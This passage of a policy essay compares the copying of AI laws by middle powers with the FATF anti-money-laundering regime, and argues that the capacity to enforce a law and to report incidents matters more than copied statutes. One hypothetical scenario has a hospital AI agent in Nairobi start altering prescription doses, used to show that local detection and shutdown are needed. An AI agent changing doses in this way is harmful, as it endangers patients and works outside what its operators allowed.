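Copying can't explain all of the failure either. If 97% of 120 countries did badly at prevention, only about four did well, so most of the rich countries evaluated must have done badly too. Perhaps money laundering is very hard to stop, or the standard requires the wrong things. Capacity still seems to matter. More than 80% of FATF's own members, which are mostly large economies, understood their risks and responded to them well, compared with 19% of countries that belonged only to a regional body.

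The recommendations aren't legally binding, but a country that fails to follow them can end up on a public list and face extra scrutiny, as CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, points out. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after FATF added the country to its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. FATF added Kenya in 2024. A finance minister whose country risks being listed has a strong reason to get a law passed before the evaluators arrive, because a law is quick to produce and easy to show them.

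The rules also hurt people who had nothing to do with money laundering. Some banks found it cheaper to drop customers connected with poor countries than to check them, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Strict identity checks can also keep people without documents from opening a bank account. FATF agreed in February 2025 to change its standards to support financial inclusion, according to NGM's *About the FATF*.

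An international list of countries with inadequate AI laws could have similar effects. Developers might stop serving a listed country instead of working out which customers in that country were risky. A Kenyan hospital could then lose a useful model because parliament had not passed a law that would have done little for the hospital.

### Looking like a regulator

The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for adopting the look of a successful institution without its ability to do the job. The comparison comes from biology, where some harmless snakes avoid predators by looking like venomous ones. A government agency can survive in a similar way, because donors and inspectors can easily see a new statute or office but struggle to tell whether it works.

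An experiment on driving licences in Delhi, published in 2007, shows how rules can fail in practice. India had a licensing office, a written law and a compulsory driving test, but most people in the experiment who got a licence had not taken the test, and many could not drive safely. Someone comparing only the rules would have found little difference between Delhi and a city with a working system.

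Officials who copy another country's law may sincerely believe that the ability to do the job will follow once they have the right law. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn that outsiders can overload a weak agency by giving it a strong agency's tasks too early. If Kenya asked a small cybersecurity team to review safety reports from every frontier developer, the team might learn little from the reports and miss ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals.

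People who favour early adoption reasonably reply that even a law a country lacks the capacity to enforce can give campaigners something to demand and an agency a reason to ask for money. But such a law can also let a minister claim that the problem is solved. FATF's record doesn't settle this, because nobody knows how well the same countries would have done without the laws.

So far, many middle powers have more expertise in frontier AI than legal power over it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has the expertise to test the most capable models but no power to order changes to them. The danger of copying rules without the capacity to enforce them is greater in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, whose pending bills contain some of the most demanding duties in the sample. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, but whether that would protect anyone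 depends on whether the commissioner could hire people who understand the models.

One expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's text closely followed the EU AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. Berkowitz and colleagues argue that a borrowed law works only if people in the country want to use it, which would make this opposition a bad sign.

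### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Weak enforcement in most countries matters much less for the development of AI than for money laundering, because a handful of companies can carry out most frontier safety duties for everyone, including users in countries that enforce their own copy of the law badly. Money laundering rules depend on local compliance, since every bank in Kenya has to check its own customers. Colombia's commercial code also depended on local institutions, because Colombian courts had to apply it themselves.

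Criminals can move money to whichever country checks least. A company that wants to train a frontier model has fewer options, because it needs a very large number of chips and only a few countries have enough. Cloud customer checks are an exception, because a customer can rent chips from abroad.

The drawback is that nearly everyone relies on the same few governments. If one of them weakened its law, a Kenyan statute that nobody can enforce against an American company would not make up for it.

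Once people start using a model, local institutions matter much more. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi sets up an AI agent to manage prescriptions, and the agent begins to change doses. The developer's tests in California may not have covered the hospital's software or how a local contractor connected the agent. Someone in Kenya has to notice the pattern, get the agent switched off and warn other hospitals. Copying a rule that requires reports within 15 days won't help much if nobody at the office receiving them can do these things.

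Many middle powers already focus their rules on how people use AI. Of the 127 bans in the mapping, 90 concern uses and only 24 concern what a model can do. But incident reporting is the weakest of the four areas, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

Several others rely on reporting systems built for another purpose. This saves time, because the office, its staff and the companies' contacts with it already exist. But those systems may cover only the events they were designed for. The Nairobi agent would have leaked no personal data and caused no outage, so a duty to report data breaches or outages would not cover it.

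Governments can fix this by changing what must be reported. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told financial businesses to use their existing reports for suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes. India's cybersecurity agency added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Both governments gave the work to people who already received reports, without needing to copy a frontier AI statute. This is much closer to what Berkowitz and colleagues mean by adaptation than translating SB 53 would be.

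A single country's reporting system will still miss some dangers. If the same model causes one odd accident in Kenya, one in Peru and one in India, each government may treat its own as a local mistake. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports across models and developers. Enacting the same text in all three countries would not help unless they also shared what they learned.

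Governments could measure how well a law works in practice without waiting for a disaster. They could agree on a mock incident, have a hospital in each country report it, and record how long someone with the power to act takes to respond and warn other users. Response times would probably vary widely among countries with identical statutes, and a country with no AI statute but an alert cybersecurity team might be the fastest.
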